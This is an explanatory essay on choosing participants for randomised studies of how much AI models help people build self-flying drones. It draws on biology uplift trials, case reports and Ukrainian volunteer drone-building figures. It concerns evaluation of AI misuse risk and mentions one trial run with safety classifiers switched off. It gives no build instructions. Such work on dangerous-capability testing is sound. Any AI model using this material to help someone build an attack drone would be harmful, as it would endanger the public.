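# Choosing participants for studies of how much AI helps people build drones

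## What an uplift study measures and why its participants matter

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give some participants the AI system and compare their performance with that of participants who work without it. AI companies and governments use the results to judge whether a model would help someone cause serious harm, and other researchers use the same method to test whether AI makes workers more productive. With drones, the worry is that a model might help someone build a self-flying aircraft that they could not have built without it. Researchers studying this risk have to decide early on whether to recruit complete novices, hobbyists, engineering students or professional engineers. That choice can change the result by a factor of several, even with the same model and task.

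### Uplift as a difference between two success rates

Organisations have used "uplift" in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such experiments, lists some of them. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute tied uplift studies to the question of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, repeats a definition that usefully specifies the comparison as being with the tools people already have, such as internet search.

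For the purpose of choosing participants, a simple definition will do. Take a stated population $P$ and a task that a person either completes or does not. Then

$$\text{uplift}(P) = \text{success rate with AI} - \text{success rate without AI},$$

where both rates refer to people from $P$. If 45% of engineering students finish the task with the model and 20% finish without it, the uplift for engineering students is 25 percentage points. The number can come out negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift study" a misnomer for that reason: some of these experiments find no improvement.

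Some researchers divide the two rates instead of subtracting them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including one with reported ratios of 2.53 for the model Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Ratios have a drawback when the starting rate is tiny. A rise from 2% to 8% is a fourfold increase, but it means six more successes per hundred people who try. The difference seems more useful for judging risk, because it can be multiplied by a guess at how many people will try.

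The phrase "for a stated population" matters as much as the subtraction, because how much a model helps depends on who is using it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, argues that uplift is too vague to measure until researchers describe the actor they have in mind, including that person's motives and resources.

### Random assignment and the control arm

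A person who has attempted to build a drone once is no longer a beginner, so researchers can't observe the same person's first attempt both with and without the model. Instead, they compare groups, called arms. The AI arm has the model and the control arm does not.

If participants chose their own arm, the keener, more confident people might all pick the AI, and the study could not separate the effect of those traits from the effect of the model. Random assignment prevents this because the arms then differ only by chance in skill, patience and any other trait that affects the outcome, and chance differences tend to shrink as the arms grow. The success rate in the control arm therefore estimates what the AI arm would have achieved without the model.

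Researchers must also decide what the control arm may use instead of the AI model. People who run these trials told Paskov and her colleagues that this varies widely, with some studies allowing only basic web search or non-AI tools and others providing human experts. For a drone build, a sensible control arm would keep the manuals, videos and hobby forums that any builder has today. Without them, the measured uplift would include everything participants could have learned from a forum.

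Keeping AI out of the control arm is also hard. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control arm probably can't get the drug. A control participant stuck on a wiring problem can easily open a free chatbot. If control participants use one and it helps them, the measured uplift will be lower than the true uplift. The interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops and letting them admit to cheating after the study without penalty. Participants also know which arm they are in, so their expectations of AI may account for some of any difference between the arms.

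### What participants would have to build

Making a drone that flies itself involves four kinds of work. The builder assembles the airframe and electronics. The builder then sets up the autopilot, the software that stabilises the drone and can fly it along a set route. Somebody has to pilot the drone by hand, at least during test flights and when the autopilot malfunctions. If the drone is to react to images from its camera, somebody also has to write or adapt navigation and vision software, which often runs on a separate small computer on board.

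AI may not help equally with all four. In the demonstration *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), AI models wrote the code for a small drone's onboard control station, and humans did the rest of the work. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026), an untrained reporter with chatbots and hired help needed months for assembly but only a day for some of the software. Neither had a comparison group, so we can't tell how the reporter would have done alone. Both cases fit the idea that current models help more with code than with hands-on work, but two anecdotes can't establish it.

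A study of this would use a harmless task, such as building a small drone that takes off from a field, follows a set course, photographs a coloured mat on the grass and lands where it started. The task involves all four kinds of work, and it is easy to judge whether a drone has completed the flight.

### Four cohorts that do not form a ladder

A cohort is a group of participants whom researchers recruit because they share a background. Four are plausible for a drone study.

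Complete novices have no training or hobby experience in electronics, drones or programming. Hobbyist FPV builders assemble and fly their own first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Engineering students are studying for a university degree in a field such as mechanical, electrical or aerospace engineering, and most have never built a drone. Professional robotics engineers design or program robots for a living.

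The table shows why the four cohorts can't be ranked from least to most skilled. Its entries are rough expectations about a typical member of each cohort and aren't based on a survey.

| Cohort | Electronics and assembly | Piloting | Autopilot set-up | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete novices | None | None | None | None |
| Hobbyist FPV builders | Strong | Strong | Some | Often none |
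| Engineering students | Some | Usually none | Usually none | Some to strong |
| Professional robotics engineers | Strong | Varies | Strong | Strong |

Novices sit at the bottom of every column and professionals near the top of most, but hobbyists and students have no order between them. A hobbyist may solder neatly, fly well and be unable to write a loop. A student may write the vision software in an afternoon and then fit the propellers the wrong way round. Adding the columns up into one skill score would give the two of them similar totals and hide exactly what a study needs to know, which is where each gets stuck and whether the model can help at that point. (Individuals vary as well. Some hobbyists are programmers by day.)

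### Floor and ceiling effects

Suppose researchers ran the harmless task with all four cohorts and got the results below. All the numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

| Cohort (invented results) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete novices | 2% | 8% | 6 points |
| Engineering students | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Hobbyist FPV builders | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
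| Professional robotics engineers | 95% | 97% | 2 points |

Two teams could test the same model on the same task without making any measurement mistakes, yet the team that recruited only students would report a large effect and the team that recruited only professionals would report almost no effect.

The novices show a floor effect, meaning the task is so hard that nearly all of them fail with or without help. With 50 novices in each arm, the expected result is one success in the control arm and four in the AI arm, a gap that chance could easily produce or erase. The professionals show a ceiling effect, meaning nearly all of them succeed either way. With 50 professionals in each arm, the expected difference is one person. Whether a study could detect gaps like these depends on its statistical power, the probability of finding an effect of a given size if it exists.

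Ceiling and floor effects limit a study in different ways. If 95% of professionals succeed unaided, no model can raise their success rate by more than five percentage points. A null result at the ceiling is therefore very weak evidence about any model, because AI might have halved the professionals' working time without changing a pass-or-fail score. If only 2% of novices succeed unaided, their success rate could rise by 98 points, but the current model cannot get them through the whole build. A better model might, so a null result at the floor can go out of date with the next release.

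Ceiling and floor effects depend on both the task and the cohort. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a robotics experiment with volunteers, none of them finished the hardest stage, but an Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience later completed it. Making a task harder reduces the ceiling effect among professionals but increases the floor effect among students, so a single pass-or-fail task is unlikely to suit all four cohorts.

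Scoring the steps of a task helps measure uplift among participants who would fail the whole task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends several well-defined measurements at key points of a procedure instead of a single yes-or-no test of uplift. A trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, listed in a table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, found no significant uplift on its main outcome but a modest benefit at intermediate steps. For a drone, the steps might be powering up the airframe, hovering stably, completing a route and taking a correct photograph. A study still has to report the final success rate, because progress through the early steps is worth little to anyone who never gets the drone to fly.

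### Target and proxy populations

The target population of a misuse study is the group researchers want to learn about, in this case people who might build a drone to do harm. Researchers cannot recruit them, because people planning an attack don't volunteer for studies, and no ethics board would let a university train them if they did. Researchers therefore have to study a proxy population, meaning other people who stand in for the target population.

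Paskov and colleagues offer the best account of how researchers handle this. For their study, led from RAND and first released in March 2026, they approached 53 practitioners and interviewed 16 who had run or were running trials with language models. The interviews covered 16 trials, of which seven were at least partly about worst-case misuse by an attacker and six concerned biology. Sample sizes ran from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Most trials used convenience samples, which consist of people who are easy to reach. The researchers found these participants through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach.

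A median of 110 participants is small for this question, because splitting them across four cohorts with two arms each leaves about 14 people per group. The interviewees came largely from American institutions and through one another's recommendations, and only one worked at an AI company, so the figures describe these 16 trials better than they describe the field. They still suggest that a drone study following common practice would have about a hundred participants, chosen mainly because they were available.

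The practitioners described two difficulties with recruitment. In security studies, researchers cannot recruit the people of most interest at all, and the students, professionals or domain experts who replace them have different motives, incentives and constraints from real adversaries. In other studies, the right people would take part but cost too much. One researcher who wanted to study lawyers used law students instead. Some teams prefer a smaller, more carefully chosen sample because its members vary less and are more likely to stay to the end, although such a sample is less representative.

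How much a poor proxy matters can be worked out, given some assumptions. Suppose that everyone in the target population resembles one of the four cohorts in skill, and gains from AI as much as that cohort does. Write $w_k$ for the share of the target population that resembles cohort $k$. Then

$$\text{uplift}(\text{target}) = \sum_k w_k \times \text{uplift}(k).$$

With the invented numbers, the uplift for a target population of 70% novices and 30% hobbyists is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.2 points, or 15.8 points if the shares are reversed. A study with a convenience sample of only engineering students would have found an uplift of 25 points in either case. That figure is correct for students, but it is about two and a half times the uplift for the first target population.

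To use the formula, a study team needs to know the uplift for each kind of person and how common each kind is among those who might build drones to do harm. A trial can measure the uplift, but the team has to get the proportions from records of real cases.

The assumption that an attacker gains as much from AI as an equally skilled hobbyist is weaker, and the attacker's gain could be larger or smaller. Someone with a strong motive may persist for months where a paid volunteer gives up after a weekend, which would raise the success rate both with and without AI. Someone hiding their plans may not dare to ask for help on a forum, which would lower the success rate without AI and give a private chatbot more room to help. Recruiting people with the right skills doesn't solve either problem, though longer deadlines and payment for success might help with the first.

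A study can at least state clearly whom it tested. McCaslin and colleagues ask AI developers who compare a model with human performance to describe the people in that comparison and how they recruited them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes further, asking researchers to define the population by its expertise in the subject and its AI literacy (skill in using AI systems, whatever the task), justify that choice, and report how the people they recruited compare with the people they wanted. The guidelines include a template for stating results, and a finding that doesn't fit it is probably overstated. Filled in with the invented figures, the template might read: among engineering students with no drone experience, four weeks' access to a named model raised the share who completed the course by 25 points, with a stated margin of error, compared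 with web search alone; claims about anyone else need further evidence. No one has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research, but a statement like this would make it hard to present a result about students as one about attackers.

### Evidence from other fields

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in which people build drones with and without AI. An unpublished one may exist, since three of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

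Several published studies are related to this subject, but they do not measure how much AI helps people build drones. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), volunteers supervised drones in a game with the help of an AI assistant. Both groups had an assistant, and nobody built anything. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) compared people with and without AI help, and participants reported a lighter workload with it, but they operated a drone in a disaster exercise rather than building one. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* tested whether AI models can fly a drone themselves, rather than help a person build one.

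Most of the evidence for choosing participants therefore comes from other fields. The trials closest in purpose are in biology, where novices attempt difficult hands-on procedures. Randomised trials with working programmers are relevant to the navigation and vision code, including one in which Anthropic examined whether AI assistance keeps developers from learning. The study most similar in kind is Anthropic's Project Fetch, in which teams programmed a robot dog to retrieve a beach ball. However, a software fault that would make a robot dog stand still or walk into a wall would make a drone crash, and its builder might have to start again from the frame, so success rates with ground robots are likely to overstate how well beginners would do with drones.

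## The case for complete novices

Most people have never soldered a wire or flown a drone. A model that enabled them to build a working self-flying aircraft would create far more capable builders than one that only helped hobbyists work faster. Results from novices also seem the easiest to interpret. If they could not have finished the build unaided, every novice who finishes with AI has gained a new ability.

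Most of AI companies' safety rules focus on whether a model "newly enables" people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. A trial with professional engineers could not show whether a model does this.

Another reason to study novices is that they can outnumber experienced builders. Suppose that 1,000 untrained people and 50 hobbyists try to build a drone, and that AI raises the success rate by 6 percentage points among the untrained and 20 among the hobbyists. With these invented figures, AI leads to 60 extra successes among the untrained and 10 among the hobbyists. The result depends on how many people in each group try to build a drone, and untrained people may not be the majority of those who try, even though nearly everyone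 is untrained.

Novices are also easy to recruit, because researchers can find them almost anywhere without contacts in flying clubs or robotics firms. They start from a similar level at the task, and because almost none of them would finish without AI, a big effect is easy to see. If nobody in a control arm of 50 finishes and six people in an AI arm of 50 do, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The same gap of six among hobbyists, say 20 against 26, could easily be luck.

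The argument for using complete novices depends on their failing without AI. The best evidence on this comes from biology, and it is not clear enough to support the argument fully.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 beginners, about half of them using AI models, attempted laboratory procedures over eight weeks. The research group Active Site ran the trial to find out whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks they couldn't otherwise do, according to one of the researchers in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

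The team advertised around Boston at universities and community events, on social media and on recruitment platforms. Applicants had to be adults with adequate English who were free for the whole study and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in three named laboratory techniques. The team excluded anyone who couldn't complete safety training or wouldn't accept random assignment or the laboratory rules. Everyone then took a four-hour course in using AI models, and an independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm.

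Participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for 39 sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The control arm could search the web, watch videos and read forums but not post in them. The AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. Retention was good, with 128 of the 153 participants (84%) attending at least 35 sessions, 64 from each arm.

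The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together use harmless materials to model how a laboratory makes a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%).

Those five people weaken the simplest argument for novices, which is that a novice who succeeds with AI could not have done it unaided. They had almost no laboratory experience and no AI, yet they completed a sequence that many would have called impossible for them. Without a control arm, AI would have seemed responsible for all four successes in the AI arm. More than half of the control arm also succeeded at growing human cells, one of the core tasks, although the researchers had expected it to depend on skills people usually learn from a mentor. The same argument about drones rests on a guess until someone measures what novices can do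 without AI, and there are at least as many free instructional videos for drones as for cell culture.

Below the main measure, the AI arm usually did a little better. The table gives the share of all participants who reached each point.

| Point reached | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell growing, full task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cell growing, intermediate milestone | 64.5% | 75.3% |
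| DNA assembly, intermediate milestone | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production, intermediate milestone | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| RNA measurement, intermediate milestone | 9.2% | 18.2% |

None of these gaps was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The gap in cell growing came closest, and it was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The AI arm also succeeded at cell growing about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a positive trend. That is fair for the steps, but the AI arm did slightly worse on the main measure.

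The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. In the DNA task, the AI arm placed its first orders sooner but was no quicker to order the right things, because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. A beginner is unlikely to spot such errors. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

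### What a result near the floor rules out

When only nine of 153 people succeed, how much uplift the results can rule out depends on whether uplift is defined as the difference between success rates or their ratio.

The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95% interval for the difference from −9.9 to 6.9. The team had designed the trial around a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, or 21.6 points, and the data exclude an effect of that size for these participants, these models and eight weeks of work. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. This is fairly clear evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent virus-makers, at least in mid-2025. It does not rule out a smaller effect that would matter over thousands of attempts, because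 an increase of 6.9 points, the top of the interval, would mean 69 extra successes per 1,000 people who try.

Completion rates were lower than almost everyone expected. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Researchers planning a drone study with novices could easily overestimate how many will finish, too. A small, inexpensive pilot in which unaided beginners attempt the whole build would give them a rough estimate.

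Hong and colleagues later pooled all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Both upper limits are 2.62, seemingly by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The 1.4 estimate is probably the best single number available on novices and hands-on work, but the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes no effect and mild harm. The estimate is also an average over laboratory tasks, and soldering a connector may not resemble any of them.

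The trial also cannot rule out a larger effect from better models or from people who are better at using them. Two-fifths of the AI arm never uploaded an image, which for a drone builder would mean never showing the model the wiring. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so more use alone may not increase the effect.

### Later evidence on novices

Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so a newer trial would be more useful than further analysis of the 153-person trial. No newer trial of hands-on laboratory work appears to exist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on the 153-person trial for its account of novices in the laboratory.

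Results differ for computer-only work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices hard questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The largest gap was on a programming task, where average scores were 0.17 without AI and 0.78 with it.

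These novices weren't much like the general public. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, but the other 47 had technical backgrounds and could already program in Python, and some participants had tested language models before. Their lack of biology experience was self-reported, and the ten non-technical participants alternated between working with and without AI rather than being randomly assigned. The contrast with the laboratory trial is still large enough to take seriously. For drones, it suggests that AI might help a novice a lot with vision code and much less with a motor that spins the wrong way. This is another reason to score the steps separately, since a drone with excellent software won't fly if it has a bad solder joint.

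One of the tasks showed no benefit from AI. Participants in both arms had received the scientific paper that the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need for searching, which AI does well. This explanation is tentative because the task had other problems, including a missing section of the instructions. Still, it suggests that giving every participant a good build manual could reduce the measured uplift.

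The Amazon and Nemesys study, from July 2026, is also more recent than the laboratory trial, but its 527 participants only wrote plans on paper. They needed some relevant coursework in three of its four subject areas. The fourth, nuclear, had no minimum, and the researchers found no material uplift there.

### Two people without a comparison group

Novices using AI have also attempted long technical projects outside trials. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists case from August 2026 is the closest to a drone study. Matt Smith, a freelance reporter with no engineering background, spent 11 months on the project, according to Mother Jones, the magazine that co-produced it.

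Smith had help from people as well as chatbots. He hired a young man who knew circuitry and remote-control vehicles, took advice from drone experts in Africa and South Asia, and then hired a local expert to interpret what one of them had told him. Some of the human advice was also wrong. After several crashes, he could fly the drone by hand and land it softly. In late July it flew a programmed route by itself and returned to within a few feet of its launch point, but it came in so fast that it was smashed. If a study scored the steps separately, he would pass on hovering and completing a route but fail on landing. He made quick progress on other onboard software, but his article describes no flight in which that software steered the aircraft.

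The other case did not involve aircraft. In 2026, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, reported on Joshua Lynch, a US Air Force cadet with no coding experience who spent three months building an application with paid versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. His mentor, a researcher at the laboratory, observed how his view of the chatbots changed. Lynch planned a battlefield tool but built one that processes documents, partly because of the chatbots' limits and partly because he ran short of time. He spent most of the three months learning what the chatbots did badly and how to work around it. The prototype worked but was not secure. It sent the documents to an outside AI model for analysis, though Lynch had thought it read them on his own computer.

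His mentor was impressed, and building a working prototype is a real achievement for someone who had never programmed. But he also took several courses in AI during the project, and, as with Smith, there was no comparison group.

A single case can show that something is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often it happens. Even if researchers had picked one novice at random and that person had succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 5%, since a rate of 5% produces a success on the first try one time in 20. A single failure is equally compatible with a rate of 95%. Smith and Lynch also weren't picked at random. Articles don't usually cover people who give up early. Smith had a film to make and money for hired help, and Lynch was on a programme that gave him a mentor.

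The cases are more useful for planning. Given Smith's 11 months, nearly all novices in a weekend study would probably score at the bottom of the scale. The study would also need a rule about hired help, because a participant who can phone an expert is no longer testing the model. The team in the biology trial blocked email and messaging on the study devices for that reason. Lynch's security hole is a reason to inspect the code as well as watch the flight, since a novice may not know what the finished product does.

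### Recruiting and screening novices

"No experience" should be defined for each kind of work in the build. The biology trial, for example, limited participants to two weeks of experience in three techniques but set no limit for using a pipette, the basic tool for measuring small volumes of liquid. Participants' average experience with pipettes was about 2.5 on a six-point scale, compared with about 0.5 for growing cells. Around 80% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many would have known the vocabulary.

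Screening only for drone experience would let in a student who has soldered for years or programmed wheeled robots. A stricter rule might admit only people who have never built or repaired a drone or radio-controlled vehicle, never set up an autopilot, never taken a programming course and never soldered beyond a school lesson or two. A few hours with a toy drone probably shouldn't disqualify anyone. Excluding everyone with any experience at all would leave unusually untechnical people, who may be as unrepresentative as the engineers the rule is meant to keep out.

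Even with a good rule, novices differ in other ways that matter. The biology participants who took a non-verbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100, and higher scorers did better at growing cells with or without AI. A schedule of four hours every weekday for eight weeks in summer suits students near a university. Holding sessions on evenings and weekends, and advertising well away from campuses, would bring in a wider range of people.

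Asking applicants about their experience is the simplest way to check it but also the easiest to abuse, because someone who wants the wage has a reason to leave out an old hobby. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of people learning about language models, instead defined novices as those who answered fewer than eight test questions correctly, but people can fail a test on purpose too. Asking for a work history and a list of courses, and then talking to each applicant for ten minutes about what they have made, should catch most of those who hide their experience.

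Vetting can shrink a large pool sharply. The Amazon and Nemesys team invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After checking each registrant by hand, the team had 527 usable participants. It wanted people with a narrow range of training, so a search for complete novices should lose fewer, but novices who are easy to find may still be hard to enrol.

Beginners are cheap by the hour but need many hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, the 156 hours of the biology trial would cost $3,900 per person, or about $600,000 for 153 people. A completion bonus helps to keep participants in the study, but a bonus for success might tempt people in the control arm to use a chatbot at home. Zhang and colleagues paid most people on their written tasks by the hour, with no reward for performance, and argue that this gave participants little reason to cheat.

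### Identity checks and the ethics of training

A novice who learns to build a self-flying drone in a study keeps the skill afterward, whereas a drug leaves the body after a trial. The more successful the training, the more people leave with that skill. With 50 people in each arm and invented success rates of 2% and 8%, about five participants would go home able to do what the researchers were worried about. This is much less of a problem with hobbyists and professionals, who could already do most of it before the study.

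The sensible minimum is to confirm each participant's identity, admit only adults and train them in person. A criminal-record check also seems reasonable where the law allows one, though neither the biology trial nor the Amazon and Nemesys study lists one among its entry conditions. Amazon and Nemesys did ask participants about citizenship and about military and other affiliations. Record checks miss anyone without a record, including a person planning a first offence. Screening by nationality or religion would be unfair and would catch almost nobody. It would also help to advertise the study truthfully as research on how beginners build a camera drone with AI, since an advertisement about attack drones might attract the wrong applicants.

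The design of the task probably protects the public more than the checks do. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so that the product of one did not feed into the next and nobody put together a complete procedure. An ethics board approved the protocol, and advisers on biosecurity, virology and national security authorised publication of the results after assessing the risks. The team acknowledges that, because the tasks were separate, the trial can't show whether anyone could carry out the whole process.

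That drawback would matter more to drone researchers, because they need to know whether the finished aircraft flies. They could leave the build undivided but give the drone a harmless job, such as photographing the coloured mat, with a light airframe and nothing that carries a load or follows people. They could also keep the hardware and the code when the study ends. Participants would still leave with general skills, but clubs and university courses teach those to anyone who enrols, so the added danger from a hundred or so identified volunteers looks small. The study would be harder to defend if the researchers switched off a model's safeguards and let novices explore whatever they liked.

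### Whether unskilled people would persist

The main objection to novices is that people with no skill seldom get far in real life, so we learn little about danger by measuring them. The Amazon and Nemesys researchers excluded people with no technical training from most of their study because, they argued, such people can't turn a model's guidance into action and face so many obstacles in a row that success is implausible. Their alternative, a minimum requirement for entry, fits engineering students better than the general public.

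Forecasters also seem to discount novice uplift somewhat. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they judged that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the biology trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a serious increase, but much less than fivefold. Laboratory ability is only one of the things an attacker needs.

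The objection is partly right, but it assumes the answer to a question that a study should test. A team that excludes untrained people can't learn whether a model enables them to follow its guidance. The five successes in the biology trial's control arm also show that some people with very little experience can complete a long procedure even without AI. Drone building may be more forgiving than laboratory biology, because hobby parts are made for amateurs, instructions are plentiful, and a builder usually finds out within seconds that something is wrong.

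There is little evidence on persistence itself. Most of the biology participants stayed for eight weeks, but they were earning a wage. Smith stayed for 11 months because he had a story to finish. Both cases suggest that untrained people keep going when they have a reason to, and someone planning an attack would have one. After 11 months such a person is hardly a novice any more, so it makes more sense to use "novice" to describe where people start.

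AI might also change who gives up. In the biology trial, more people in the AI arm started the tasks, the point at which a discouraged beginner working alone at home might stop. Paying participants by the hour would hide part of that effect, because discouraged people in both arms would stay for the money. Researchers could instead pay a flat fee for a few required sessions, leave the workshop open in the evenings, and count how many unpaid hours people in each arm choose to work.

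## The case for hobbyist FPV drone builders

Hobbyists who build FPV drones are already past the point where most novices would get stuck. They own soldering irons and spare parts, can fly by hand, and repair what they crash. Many of them lack the software for autonomous flight, and current models seem to help more with software than with hands-on work. The case for recruiting them is that they need a model's help only with the software, so a small gain in knowledge might be enough for them to complete a self-flying drone.

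A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a builder has to finish the hands-on work before the software. In the invented results above, AI raised hobbyists' success from 40% to 60%. That could happen if 80% of hobbyists finish the hands-on work and AI raises the share of those who then finish the software from 50% to 75%. Novices' success could rise from 2% to 8% if only 10% finish the hands-on work and AI raises the share of those who then finish the software from 20% to 80%. AI helps novices much more with the software, but their overall success rises by only 6 points, compared with 20 for hobbyists, because most novices never have a drone to run the software on. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the hands-on work. If it helped many more novices finish that work, the hobbyists' advantage would shrink.

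Hobbyists are also used to repairing their drones, which matters because new navigation software tends to cause crashes. A hobbyist who can replace a motor the same evening gets another chance to correct the code, while a novice may be unable to fly again that month. Hobbyists will probably also notice bad advice about wiring, but those who have never programmed lack the experience to notice bad code.

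Only indirect evidence suggests that the remaining step is short. Interfax-Ukraine's *Victory Drones and F-Drones launch engineering course for military* describes a three-week intensive course in the technical side of drones, which soldiers can join after an online engineering course and an entrance test. This suggests that someone who can assemble a drone could learn to handle it at a technical level in weeks rather than years, at least with good teachers. It doesn't show how long a hobbyist working alone would need to write vision software. The large gains on programming tasks that Zhang and colleagues found don't show this either, because most of their participants already knew Python.

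### How many hobbyists there are

In the United States, people who fly drones or model aircraft for fun must register with the aviation regulator, the FAA, if the aircraft weighs 250 grams or more. Recreational registrations had passed 1.66 million by the end of 2025, but that total includes everyone who has ever signed up. Only about 323,000 people held a valid registration in 2025, 18% fewer than the year before.

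Most recreational drone flyers probably don't build their own drones. The FAA surveyed registered flyers about their activity in 2025, and about 25,000 recreational flyers described what they fly.

| What they fly | Share of respondents | Average aircraft owned | Average flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones only | 71% | 1.8 | 26 |
| Model aircraft only | 17% | 13.5 | 143 |
| Both | 10% | 11.2 | 99 |

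These groups are based on whether people fly drones, model aircraft or both, not on whether they build their own. But someone who has one or two drones and flies every other week most likely bought them ready to fly. Builders are probably most common among people who fly both, although some builders fly only drones and some people who own a dozen model aeroplanes have never built one.

Ten percent of the active registry would be about 32,000 people, and that may be too many. The survey overrepresented people with three or more registered aircraft, who made up 34% of the recreational respondents but only 8% of the active registry, and the published shares don't appear to correct for this. But the registry misses hobbyists whose drones all weigh under 250 grams, as many small FPV drones do. It also misses people who fly for fun under a commercial registration, who were 27% of the commercial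 operators in the survey. So the number of American FPV builders seems more likely to be in the tens of thousands than the hundreds of thousands, but this is a rough guess.

The registry can't settle the matter, because one entry may cover a single home-built drone or several. The owner can register just the serial number of a small radio module that broadcasts the drone's identity, then move the module from one aircraft to another.

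British registrations have a similar weakness. Britain issues an Operator ID, which is a registration, and a separate Flyer ID, which shows that the holder has passed a test. Pressat's *UK Drone Flyer ID Renewals Collapse*, a press release about figures from the Civil Aviation Authority (2025), suggests that a significant number of people passed the test once and then stopped flying. A recruiter who wrote to everyone with a Flyer ID would reach many people with no current interest in drones, let alone in building them.

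### How quickly a beginner learns to assemble a drone

Since 2023, volunteer groups in Ukraine have taught thousands of civilians to assemble FPV drones for the army. Their records are the best available evidence of how fast a novice becomes a hobbyist without relying on AI, though some volunteers may have asked chatbots for help.

The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine pins hopes on home-made drones to counter Russia* describes an IT specialist with no drone experience who took about ten hours to build his first drone, including some waiting for deliveries. Later drones took him three hours. The Brussels Times' *In a secret location in Brussels, Europeans are doing 'something tangible'* reports similar times from Wings for Europe, a charity registered in Luxembourg that runs assembly workshops in several countries. Martyn's *Lviv Polytechnic students joined a volunteer initiative to make drones*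 reports that computer-engineering students at the Ukrainian university assembled a drone in a single lesson after taking two online courses.

| Builders | Time for a beginner | Time with experience |
|---|---|---|
| IT specialist (The Kyiv Independent) | About 10 hours | 3 hours |
| Wings for Europe volunteers (The Brussels Times) | About 8 hours | 3 to 4 hours |
| Lviv Polytechnic students (Martyn) | 5 hours | 40 minutes, for professionals |

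Beginners' work was also good. The largest course, People's FPV, required no engineering background. By January 2024, its participants had handed over more than 100 drones. Over 80% arrived in working order, and the rest needed minor fixes (Tyshchenko, 2024, *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Minister urges Ukrainians to assemble first-person view drones*). Another group, SocialDrone, had received about 5,000 drones by April 2024 and had tested and forwarded 4,500 (The Washington Post, 2024, *As Ukraine runs low on ammo, civilians build troops DIY drones*). Some of the other 500 may have been waiting for a test, so they weren't necessarily failures.

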